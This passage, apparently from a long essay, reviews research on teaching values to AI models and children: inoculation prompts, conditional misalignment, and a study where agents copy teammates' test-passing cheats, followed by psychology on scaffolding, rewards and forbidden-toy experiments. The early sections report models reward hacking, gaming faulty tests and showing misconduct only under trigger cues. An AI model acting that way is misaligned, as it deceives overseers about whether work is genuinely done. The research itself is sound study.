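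Wording can matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many such prompts fail to bring out the unwanted trait at all, possibly because the untrained model refuses to misbehave. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and in two of six models the technique increased compliance with later requests to misbehave.

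Both 2025 teams trained models to imitate examples. Jose and Stastny tested inoculation with reinforcement learning instead, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on coding problems that rewarded cheating. A prompt that described cheating as acceptable did not stop the model from learning to cheat, but the model's broader conduct stayed about as good as that of models that had never learned to cheat.

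They then trained the model on about 56,000 documents presenting the same idea before the reinforcement learning. Afterwards, its responses favored reward hacking, even in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, its broader behavior was worse than that of models with no protection. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

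The rewards favoured cheating in every case, so the difference came from how the trainers presented it. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with being misaligned. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical opinions that the model did not already associate with it, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. They note that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in similar experiments, so even these prompts, the better of the two methods, may not work reliably.

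### Bad conduct behind a cue

A model that learns to misbehave only when asked may still misbehave after the request is removed, because prompts its trainers wouldn't count as requests may have the same effect. Tan and colleagues themselves noticed that a prompt describing the model as a writer of insecure code could bring broad misconduct back.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other system prompts. Even with a harmless one, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", the trained model misbehaved in ways the original model did not under the same prompt.

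Their most dramatic case used 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary answers. After training on these, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 answers. The researchers then trained new copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these copies almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training instruction again. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction with similar words but the opposite meaning. Results differed widely between runs, and another inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

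These experiments trained models to imitate answers that other models had written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own false trivia answers. With the exact inoculation prompt, it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect on the version trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it. The criticism therefore still applies to reinforcement learning, though it may be less serious there than for imitation.

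More ordinary remedies can hide bad conduct in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. Another model learned from insecure code and then from 10,000 examples of good conduct. It almost never misbehaved in ordinary tests. When it had to format its answers as computer code, it misbehaved about ten times as often, though still only 0.41 percent of the time.

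Good conduct of this kind is closer to compliance than to a value, because it depends on certain cues being absent, and the teacher may not know what they are. It can still be useful, since the model behaves well in most situations and the cues cause less misconduct than the original training would have. But passing standard tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave when a prompt resembles its training.

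### Cheating learned from teammates

A situation can also change a model's behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with faulty tests, taken from ImpossibleBench, and explicitly told them not to cheat. To stay honest, an agent had to let its program fail the faulty test or point out the fault. In most of the experiments, all the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with its internal settings fixed.

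Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which labelled each one as accepted or rejected according to whether it passed the tests. The effect of the record depended on what was in it:

| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit later reversed | 68% |
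| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The label clearly mattered, and Vaid's main explanation is that agents took acceptance as permission. But agents could also see in the record that one program had passed when every correct one failed, which may be why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

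Telling agents how their code would be graded was enough to make many of them cheat. When agents working alone read one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Nobody trained these agents to seek the grader's approval during the experiment, although their earlier training may have taught them to.

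Honest teammates could reduce cheating if they spoke up early. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent did if the record already showed that the cheat had been accepted.

The effect lasted about as long as the agent's memory of the conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, where the new record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 percent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had started with an empty record. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where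 each saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Other models varied in how easily they were influenced. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Some models can evidently resist this pressure, presumably because of their earlier training. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

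### Which influence prevails

When training directly rewards a behaviour, models usually learn it despite earlier teaching, as long as they sometimes try it. The models that Khursheed and colleagues taught almost never cheated on one set of problems at first, but they learned to cheat when practice rewarded it. The main exception is Therapy Talk, where harmless replies could also earn high ratings. Good conduct is easier to preserve when the model loses little reward by it.

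Situations have more influence over behavior that the reward does not determine. They affected which users a model exploited, whether learning to cheat at code made a model worse in other ways, and whether a model used a trick it was already capable of. Timing also mattered. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a prompt present during rewarded practice limited the damage, while documents the model had read beforehand did not.

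A good situation is still not a substitute for a correct reward. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of their coding problems with the loopholes closed. Those models behaved about as well in other settings as the models trained with the inoculation prompt, and they had not learned to cheat.

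## Scaffolding and apprenticeship

In those experiments, the prompt or the teammates were either present or gone. Adults who teach children usually withdraw their help more gradually, and psychologists have studied this for about fifty years. Some ran experiments on tutoring, which mostly measured skill. Others observed children and apprentices taking on the work of a family or a trade. It is easier to see what people come to care about in these observations than in the tutoring experiments, but harder to determine why.

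Much of this research refers to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Pea's *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004) describes Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" as the gap between the problems a child can solve alone and the harder ones the child can solve with help from an adult or a more capable peer. Two children who do equally well alone can have different zones, and Vygotsky thought that what a child can do with help was more useful for planning lessons than what the child can do alone.

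### A tutor and a wooden pyramid

The word "scaffolding" comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), and Vygotsky never used it. The paper describes six things a tutor did while teaching young children to build a pyramid from wooden blocks, which was too hard for them to do alone. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, counts three of these as cognitive and three as motivational.

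| Function | What the tutor does | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing degrees of freedom | simplifies the task so that the child has fewer choices to make | the task |
| Marking critical features | points out what matters | the task |
| Demonstration | shows an ideal version of the solution | the task |
| Recruitment | gets the child interested | motivation |
| Direction maintenance | keeps the child working towards the goal | motivation |
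| Frustration control | stops mistakes from becoming too upsetting | motivation |

None of the six is a reward for a correct move. A tutor may well praise a frustrated child while calming them, so scaffolding can involve social reward, but most of the teaching happens in other ways.

This fitted Jerome Bruner's other work at the time. In *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 talk, Wood (2021) recalls that Bruner was arguing against the view that reinforcement explains how babies learn to reach. Bruner and Barbara Koslowski filmed babies who were still too weak to reach. The babies made small grasping movements when they saw a small object and threw open their arms when they saw a large one. They seemed to be trying to reach before they had ever succeeded, so a successful reach could not have taught them to try.

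Scaffolding relies on the learner already having an aim. Stone (1998) explains in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* that, in the original theory, a child has to understand what it is trying to build before help with the building can do any good. The child building a pyramid is like the meerkat pup, which was hungry before anyone brought it a scorpion. A tutor can get a child interested in blocks for an afternoon, but the theory doesn't address whether the child will want to build anything next week.

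### More help after failure, less after success

Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*, turned good tutoring into a procedure. They ranked help in five levels, from general encouragement up to showing the child exactly what to do. The tutor then follows what they called the contingent shift principle:

1. Give help at one level and see whether the child manages that part of the pyramid.
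2. If the child fails, make the next help one level more explicit.
3. If the child succeeds, make the next help one level less explicit.

Suppose a child always succeeds with help at level 4 and always fails at level 3. The rule then alternates between the two levels, so the child succeeds half the time until it learns to manage with level 3. (Designers of automatic curricula for simulated agents chose a similar target when they favoured levels that an agent solves about half the time.)

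In the 1978 experiment, 32 three-year-olds learned to build the pyramid, eight by each of four methods. One group got contingent help, the second only spoken instructions, and the third only demonstrations. With the fourth, the "swing" group, the tutor alternated between the most and least explicit help regardless of how the child was doing. Afterwards each child tried the pyramid alone, and those who had received contingent help did significantly better than the rest.

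Hendrick puts the difference at 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, even the lower figure means that a random child from the contingent group would outscore a random child from a comparison group about 99 times in 100. Stone pointed out that nobody had tested the children's skill before the lessons, which left the result ambiguous. The experiment still became one of the foundations of teacher training, and nobody repeated it directly for more than forty years.

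*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 1978 experiment in a preregistered study that randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of instruction. The lessons took about as long as the originals, and the tutors followed their instructions 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in 1978. Contingent help gave no advantage when the children later worked alone. According to Hendrick, the groups didn't differ reliably in what they built, how efficiently they built it or how independently they worked, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect.

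The new result deserves much more weight. Even if all the methods worked equally well, two groups of eight children would differ by half a standard deviation or more about a third of the time. Two groups of 71, roughly the size of those in the replication, would differ that much about three times in a thousand.

Chance in assigning the children to groups is a weak explanation for the 1978 result, because it would almost never produce a difference of more than three standard deviations. Hendrick reports that the three comparison groups performed similarly in both experiments. Only the original contingent group stood out, with its eight children making far more attempts at the task. They may have been unusually keen, or their tutor may have encouraged them in some way that the written rule leaves out, but no one can check this now. If the tutor did encourage them, the effect on their motivation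 mattered more than the adjustment of help.

The rule might still work for older children. Smit told Hendrick that loss of attention was common, and that the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones. Stone describes a 1993 experiment by Day and Cordon in which 64 third-graders learned to solve problems with a balance scale. Those whose help depended on what they had just done learned faster and retained more. In another experiment, three-year-olds who got carefully calibrated help with a puzzle improved more than others. But an experimenter taught the first group and the children's own mothers taught the second, so calibration was not the only difference.

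Wood had also become less confident about rules. In his 2002 talk he still recommended help that depends on what the learner is doing, but he counted timing among a tutor's hardest problems. The contingent rule specifies how much help to give next and leaves the tutor to decide when to give it. A child who has stopped may be stuck or may be about to correct a mistake, and Wood admitted that he did not know how good teachers tell when to step in.

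### Why other scaffolds seem to work

Although that replication failed, many other studies have found that scaffolding helps. *Effects of regulated learning scaffolding on regulation strategies and academic performance*, a meta-analysis of support for students learning to manage their own studying, pooled 138 results from 46 articles published between 2010 and 2021. The average effect was 0.587 standard deviations. At that size, a student with the support would outperform one without it about 66 percent of the time.

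Both findings can be right. Every child in the replication got help of some kind, and the experiment tested whether one way of adjusting it was better than the others. Studies of educational scaffolds more often compare students who get some support with students who get less or none. So help can be valuable even if adjusting its level after each success or failure adds nothing.

The pooled results and the replication also differ in the outcomes they cover. Of the 138 pooled results, about three-quarters concerned the strategies students used to manage their studying, and only 34 concerned academic performance. The replication measured what children could do after the help had stopped, which is a harder test. The pooled results also varied a good deal, so their average poorly predicts how well any particular scaffold will work.

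Even a skill can stay tied to the situation where the child learned it. Stone describes a study that followed 17 mothers and their babies through games such as peekaboo. The mothers gave less help as the babies got better at the games. The babies showed skills in the games, such as finding their hidden mother, at least a month before they showed the same skills in a less interactive setting.

Pyramid experiments provide little evidence about values either way, because a child may learn to build a pyramid without caring about pyramids. To test whether the child cares, an experimenter could leave the blocks out the following week and see whether the child chooses them over other toys.

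### Newcomers with real work

Outside the laboratory, helpers often withdraw their help gradually during work that needs doing anyway. Stone recounts Patricia Greenfield's observations of mothers in rural southern Mexico teaching their daughters to weave. A mother combined instructions with showing and guiding when her daughter was a beginner. As the daughter gained experience, the mother relied more on words alone, and over a single session she moved from commands to less direct suggestions.

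*Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger, is the best-known account of this kind of learning. In it, newcomers begin with tasks that are peripheral but real. Apprentice tailors in Liberia started by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewed whole garments, and only later cut out the cloth, where a mistake is expensive. This reverses the order in which a tailor makes a garment, so apprentices had handled many finished clothes before they had to start one.

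Lave and Wenger describe one apprenticeship that worked badly. In some American supermarkets, trainee butchers spent their time at a wrapping machine, where they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat. They were doing real work, but they learned little of the trade. A place in the group is only useful if the newcomer can watch the harder work and has some way of moving towards it.

Alcoholics Anonymous is the case that comes closest to teaching a value. Newcomers listen to longtime members tell their life stories and gradually learn to tell their own in the same form, as the story of an alcoholic who no longer drinks. Lave and Wenger treat a change of identity like this as part of learning any trade, so an apprentice who is learning to sew is also becoming a tailor.

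This is a plausible description of how people acquire commitments, but it doesn't test what causes them. People usually join Alcoholics Anonymous because they already want to stop drinking. Members praise one another's sobriety, and those who relapse may leave, so a researcher who interviews long-standing members is talking to the people for whom the program worked. Similarly, a master in a trade chooses apprentices, corrects their bad work and can send lazy ones home.

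### Children who pitch in

The psychologist Barbara Rogoff and her colleagues have found something like apprenticeship in ordinary family life, especially in communities of Indigenous heritage in the Americas. They call it Learning by Observing and Pitching In. Children are present while adults work, and the adults expect them to watch and to join in when they are ready (López-Fraire and Correa-Chávez, *Resilient Cultural Practices in Mexican Immigrant Families*, 2025). Middle-class families more often keep children out of adult work and give them activities that prepare them for it.

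Adults may not need to create the wish to help, because toddlers seem to have it already. Wood recalls an experiment in which toddlers learned to get cookies out of a tube by pressing a lever. Once they had eaten their fill, they spontaneously helped other toddlers who were struggling with the tube. Coppens (2015), in *Parental Guidance and Children's Development of Collaborative Initiative*, calls it a developmental puzzle that some children later stop helping. The paper cites observations that toddlers in one Yucatec Maya community spent more than a quarter of the day watching or contributing to household work on their own initiative, while children of eight to ten in middle-class Los Angeles spent 2 percent of the day on housework.

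Coppens and Rogoff (2021), in *Cultural variation in the early development of initiative in children's prosocial helping*, compared two- and three-year-olds with six- and seven-year-olds by interviewing 64 mothers in the United States, half of Mexican heritage and half middle-class European Americans. Most two- and three-year-olds in both communities helped voluntarily, though the Mexican-heritage children did so more. At six or seven, the Mexican-heritage children usually still helped on their own initiative. The European American children seldom did, and mostly helped when adults managed them or as part of a deal. Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2025) put the share of these older European American children who regularly took the initiative at less than a third. Only 12 mothers in each community had a child of that age, so less than a third is at most three children.

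Mothers might also describe their children as they would like them to be. López-Fraire, Rogoff and Alcalá (2024) therefore watched children as well as asking about them. An unfamiliar instructor visited each family and led two siblings, aged 6 to 10, through a science craft project. Each session gave the children 15 chances to help without being asked, such as by picking up spilled objects. Nineteen of the sibling pairs came from Mexican-heritage families who were familiar with Indigenous practices and had little schooling. These children helped the instructor more than the 19 pairs from highly schooled European American families did.

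In an online discussion of the study, Rogoff, Alcalá and López Fraire (2018) said that the gap was widest for jobs that did nothing for the child's own project, such as tidying things that were no longer needed. That makes it harder to attribute the difference to some children being more eager to finish their prints. *Helping Without Being Asked as a Cultural Practice*, a thesis reporting an earlier form of the research, also found that children who helped the instructor more tended to take more initiative at home.

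A third group of nineteen pairs came from Mexican-heritage families with a lot of schooling. According to their mothers, these children helped at home without being asked, but they did little to help the instructor. Helping at home but not in a lesson looks like compliance, much like a language model refusing harmful requests only in plain chats. Rogoff and colleagues interpret the difference more generously. They suggest that the children know where help is welcome, since a teacher may not want any. If this is right, the same children should start helping once an instructor makes it clear that help is wanted.

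### How much depends on upbringing

*Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that children who do few chores become unhelpful people. The researchers tested 336 children aged 4 to 9 in Germany, Kenya, Namibia, Bolivia and Argentina. Each child watched a same-age peer play a marble game that went wrong in two ways. Sometimes a broken container spilled the marbles, which the player could easily pick up alone. At other times the player couldn't open a box, and only the watching child knew how.

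When the box was stuck, the estimated chance that the watching child would help was between 75 and 88 percent in all six societies. It was 85 percent for German children, who have few duties at home. When the marbles spilled, the range was wider, from 45 to 76 percent, and helping became less common with age in every society.

These children were helping each other in a game, which differs from clearing up after an adult. Still, children raised in very different ways are evidently willing to help someone who is stuck. If pitching in produces a distinctive value, it is probably narrower, such as treating the group's work as one's own even when nobody is struggling. One child in the research by Rogoff and colleagues came close to expressing this, saying it wouldn't feel right to watch television while everyone else was cleaning.

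The families also differ in more than how they handle chores. Mothers with more schooling tend to have fewer children and more experience of city life, and any of these could matter. Rogoff reports finding the same cultural differences in earlier research in Guatemala and the United States when the families had similar numbers of children, which weakens the case for family size as the explanation. Schooling doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. López-Fraire and Correa-Chávez interviewed 20 parents in California, nearly all from Mexican immigrant families. They expected children to help less in families with more schooling, but the children helped at home in every family.

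The child could also be influencing the parent, because a toddler who is pleasant to work with will get more invitations to help. Rogoff instead starts with the parents, and says that middle-class European American parents often find a two-year-old's help a nuisance. They do the housework while the child is asleep, send it off to play or give it pretend work, and after some years the child stops offering. Only an experiment could separate the two effects. Duncan, in *Raising Helpful Toddlers*, made a start by teaching parents some of the practices found in Indigenous-heritage families. The parents' confidence rose by 0.58 standard deviations between two questionnaires, and many said that chores were less stressful. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the toddlers will be more helpful at seven.

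### Correction, praise and pocket money

These families also give feedback. Rogoff told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that children get "feedback and corrections on their contributions" while they work alongside others. Kärtner (2018), in *Beyond dichotomies*, cites evidence that toddlers help more, both at the time and later, if their mothers encouraged and acknowledged them early in their second year. Learning by pitching in therefore combines an arranged situation with steady social reward, and observation alone can't show how much each contributes.

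Rogoff distinguishes between kinds of correction. A professor who is writing an article with a student will change much of what the student drafts, and the student may contribute all the more. If the same professor corrects the student's answer in front of a class, the student may stop contributing. The edits improve an article they both want finished, while the classroom correction is a judgment of the student. This is close to Dewey's idea of the learner as a partner in a shared activity. The distinction would also explain how criticism could help in one setting and harm in another, though Rogoff offers it as an opinion, not a finding.

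The families' use of reward differs most plainly with money. In *Supporting children's initiative*, Coppens and Alcalá (2015) asked university students about their childhoods. European American students remembered an allowance as payment for assigned chores. Mexican-heritage students had also received pocket money, but as a gift that didn't depend on chores or good behaviour, and they said this had kept their attention on working with the family. Several of the mothers in Alcalá's research also advised against forcing or even asking children to help, because a child who helps on request learns to wait to be asked.

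This could be because paying for help teaches children to work for pay, or because parents resort to payment when their children have already stopped helping. Students' memories aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Doing so requires rewarding some children for helping, leaving others unrewarded, and seeing who goes on helping when the rewards stop.

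## Rewards and arranged choices in experiments with children

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave toddlers repeated chances to help an adult who had dropped something. At first, some children received a material reward for helping, some received praise and some received nothing. After the rewards stopped, children who had received the material reward helped in roughly half of the trials, while those in the other two groups helped in more than four-fifths.

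After the rewards stopped, the children who had received them helped less often than the children who never had. If the rewards had merely stopped working, the two groups should have helped about equally often. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that early helping is intrinsically motivated, meaning that children do it for its own sake, and that material rewards can weaken this motive. This supports the idea that paying for chores can itself make children less willing to do them. But each group had only about a dozen children, and the test came soon after the rewards.

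Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found something similar when sharing required a sacrifice. They gave each of 96 three-year-olds a material reward, praise or a neutral response for sharing equally. The children could then even out an unfair division by giving up some of their own share. Children who had received the material reward were less willing to do so, whether they had earned the goods with a partner, received them as a windfall or had sole control of the division.

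In a replication with four-year-olds, Zapata (2024, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*) rewarded some children for picking up fallen objects and then stopped the rewards. None of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is closer to a failure to find the 2008 study's effect, though Zapata describes it as in line with that study. Picking up an object may be so easy for four-year-olds that nearly all of them do it whether or not they were rewarded before, in which case the task couldn't have detected a weaker motive.

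### Certificates for drawing

In the best-known experiment on reward and motivation, *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for drawing and surprised a second group with the same certificate after they drew. A third group neither expected nor received one.

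One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out during ordinary free play and offered no certificates. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9 percent of their time drawing, compared with 17 percent for those who had received no certificate and 18 percent for those who had received one as a surprise.

Getting a certificate can't explain the difference, because the children who weren't expecting one got one too. Lepper and colleagues explained it as overjustification. A child who draws to earn a certificate has two good reasons to draw, and may conclude that the certificate was the real one. Drawing then seems like a means to something else, so the child has less reason to draw when no reward is offered.

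This explanation assumes that the child had an interest to lose, and psychologists had reason to think that such interests exist. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a look back at experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971, recalls that behaviourist theories had trouble explaining play and exploration, which appear without outside reinforcement. Lepper and Henderlong (2000) give the example of young children, who put enormous effort into learning to walk and talk, apparently without much instruction or reward. Deci had found that paying college students to work on an interesting activity could reduce their interest in it.

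Free play is a good test of whether a child has a value or was only complying, because the adults are no longer offering anything. The test is narrow, though, since Lepper and colleagues measured only one activity and two weeks is a short time.

### Two meta-analyses that disagreed

By the 1990s there were enough experiments to pool, and two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, analysed 96 experiments and concluded that reward does not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. The only harm they found was that people spent slightly less time on an activity after they had expected a tangible reward just for doing it.

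Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* and found that several kinds of reward reduced intrinsic motivation. Their figures are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means that rewarded people showed less interest than unrewarded people.

| Reward | What people chose to do later | How interested they said they were |
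|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing well | −0.28 | no reliable effect |
| Praise and other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect size of −0.40 means that someone rewarded for taking part would show more interest than someone who wasn't about 39 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the reward had no effect. This is a modest effect, but tangible rewards tended to reduce interest more in children than in college students, and praise tended to increase it less.

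Part of the disagreement comes from averaging different kinds of reward. If half of a set of experiments offered prizes for taking part and the other half offered praise, the average effect would be about (−0.40 + 0.33)/2, or −0.04. Rewards would then seem to have almost no effect, although prizes and praise had opposite effects.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the choice of activities. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had combined dull tasks with interesting ones, since rewards can't reduce people's interest in a task that never interested them. Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated the two kinds of task in another meta-analysis in 2001. They found that rewards made people choose dull tasks more often later. On interesting tasks, rewards did harm when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to how well people did.

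The two sides therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that praise helps, and that expecting a prize just for doing something enjoyable makes people do less of it later. They still disagree about prizes for doing well, which might raise people's interest by showing them that they are competent, but might also lower it by making them feel managed.

The apparent effect of prizes also depends on the measure, because prizes reduced the time people spent on an activity more than the interest they reported in it. A child who leaves the pens alone may enjoy drawing as much as ever and be waiting for another offer of a prize. But few four-year-olds can report their own interest accurately, so behaviour is probably still the better measure for them.

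Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) later reviewed research on how incentives and intrinsic motivation together predict performance. Their review doesn't settle the older dispute, because people can perform well for an incentive and lose interest once it is gone.

For a teacher who wants to instil a value, the most useful result is that rewards affect dull and interesting tasks differently. A prize is risky when the learner already cares about the activity, as toddlers seem to care about helping. If the learner doesn't care yet, a prize is much less risky and may be what gets them to try it.

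### The forbidden toy

A severe threat will stop a child from doing something, but the child may still want to do it. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested whether a milder threat could also make the child want to do it less.

The experiment involved 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, aged about four. An experimenter whom the children knew showed each child five toys, such as a battery-powered tank and a steam shovel, then offered them two at a time to learn how the child ranked all five. He put the child's second favourite on a table and said that he had to leave for a few minutes, and that the child could play with the other toys but not with that one. In the mild version of the threat, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all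 his toys home and would never come back.

The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, then returned and had the child rank the toys again. Each child went through both the mild and the severe threat, about 45 days apart, and half started with the mild one. No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it.

Several weeks after both sessions, Aronson and Carlsmith ran half of the children through a third version, in which the experimenter made no threat and took the second-favourite toy with him when he left.

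| What the experimenter did | Ranked the toy higher | No change | Ranked it lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Made a severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Took the toy away | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The third version was needed because a severe threat might have made the toy more attractive by itself. It apparently didn't, since removing the toy without a threat had almost the same effect. Perhaps the children grew tired of the four toys they could play with, or the experimenter's attention made the fifth seem special. The mild threat lowered some children's ranking of the toy even though the toy otherwise tended to become more attractive.

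In the terms used for simulated agents, the two threats changed the reward the child expected for playing with the toy, and removing the toy changed the dynamics. All three methods produced the same behaviour for ten minutes, but only the mild threat made any child like the toy less. It left the child a real choice and only a weak outside reason to choose as the adult wished. Removing the toy did no better than threatening a heavy punishment, so the experiment doesn't favour situations over rewards as such.

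Aronson and Carlsmith also checked whether the change lasted by looking at how the children ranked the toys at the start of their second session. Of the 11 who had started with the mild threat, 5 still ranked the toy lower, compared with 2 of the 11 who had started with the severe threat. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 36 percent of the time. Aronson and Carlsmith thought it ambitious to expect a lasting effect from one mild threat, and suggested that a permanent change would need mild threats over a long period.

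Jonathan Freedman tested persistence with a better measure in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told children not to play with a very desirable toy, using either a strong or a weak threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, those who had resisted got another chance to play with it, this time without a threat. Children who had resisted under the weak threat were less likely to play with the toy than those who had resisted under the strong one.

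Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to showing a lasting value, because Freedman measured what children did after the threat was gone. A possible flaw is that he retested only the children who had resisted the toy. If a weak threat stops fewer children than a strong one, the children it stops may be those who wanted the toy least to begin with. This can't explain Aronson and Carlsmith's immediate result, since all the children in their experiment resisted the toy under both threats.

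### Discomfort or inference?

Aronson and Carlsmith designed their experiment to test cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict, and they change one to relieve the discomfort. A child who avoids a toy under a severe threat has no conflict, because the threat fully explains the avoidance. Under a mild threat, wanting the toy conflicts with not playing with it, and the child can resolve the conflict by deciding that the toy isn't very good.

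Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as a rival explanation that doesn't depend on discomfort. It holds that people work out what they like partly by watching what they do, much as an observer would. OpenTextBC's *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* uses this theory to explain the forbidden-toy experiment. Children notice that they avoided the toy, see no strong outside reason for it, and conclude that the toy can't have been very appealing.

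Self-perception also explains the drawing experiment. A child who expects a certificate has an outside reason to draw, so attributes less of the drawing to enjoyment. Dissonance explains this less easily, because a child who likes drawing and draws for a certificate has no conflicting beliefs. But both theories could be right, with discomfort changing people's attitudes when they act against their wishes and inference changing them when they don't.

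The forbidden-toy experiments still seem to lack a large modern replication, but researchers have repeated a related experiment with adults, as Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Dissonance*. In 2024, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran an essay-writing study with almost 5,000 students in 19 countries. Some students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. The researchers told half of these writers that they were free to refuse and simply assigned the essay to the rest. For decades, researchers had thought that dissonance changes people's attitudes only if they feel free to refuse.

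Both groups moved towards the position they had argued for by about one point on a nine-point scale, and being offered a choice made no difference. Writing the essay changed attitudes more than writing about a neutral topic. It also caused more discomfort, as dissonance theory predicts, although the researchers chose that comparison afterwards. Critics of the replication replied that students who *felt* freer changed more, regardless of their instructions. The replication team answered that this explanation was also found after the fact.

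The participants were adults writing essays, and the experiment varied whether they were offered a choice rather than the size of a threat, so it doesn't overturn the results with toys. But if feeling free to refuse matters so little to students, we should be less confident in the most natural explanation of those results, that this feeling was what influenced the 22 preschoolers.

### Rewards as messages

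Both theories assume that children interpret the pressure on them, and adults seem to rely on this. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two reasons a teacher might give a dog a biscuit. The teacher might mean it as an incentive to repeat an action or as a message that the action was correct.

For a single action, such as pressing a lever, the two are equivalent. They differ when an action is one step on a longer route. Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of squares as a yard, where a simulated dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are garden, which the dog should avoid. People responded to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) through −0.5 (a scolding) and +0.5 (praise)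 to +1 (treats).

Suppose a teacher praises every correct step, scolds every wrong one and gives treats for entering the house. The dog could then walk in a circle:

| Step | Move | Feedback | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | right, along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | down through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
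| 6 | left, out of the garden | +0.5 | 1.0 |

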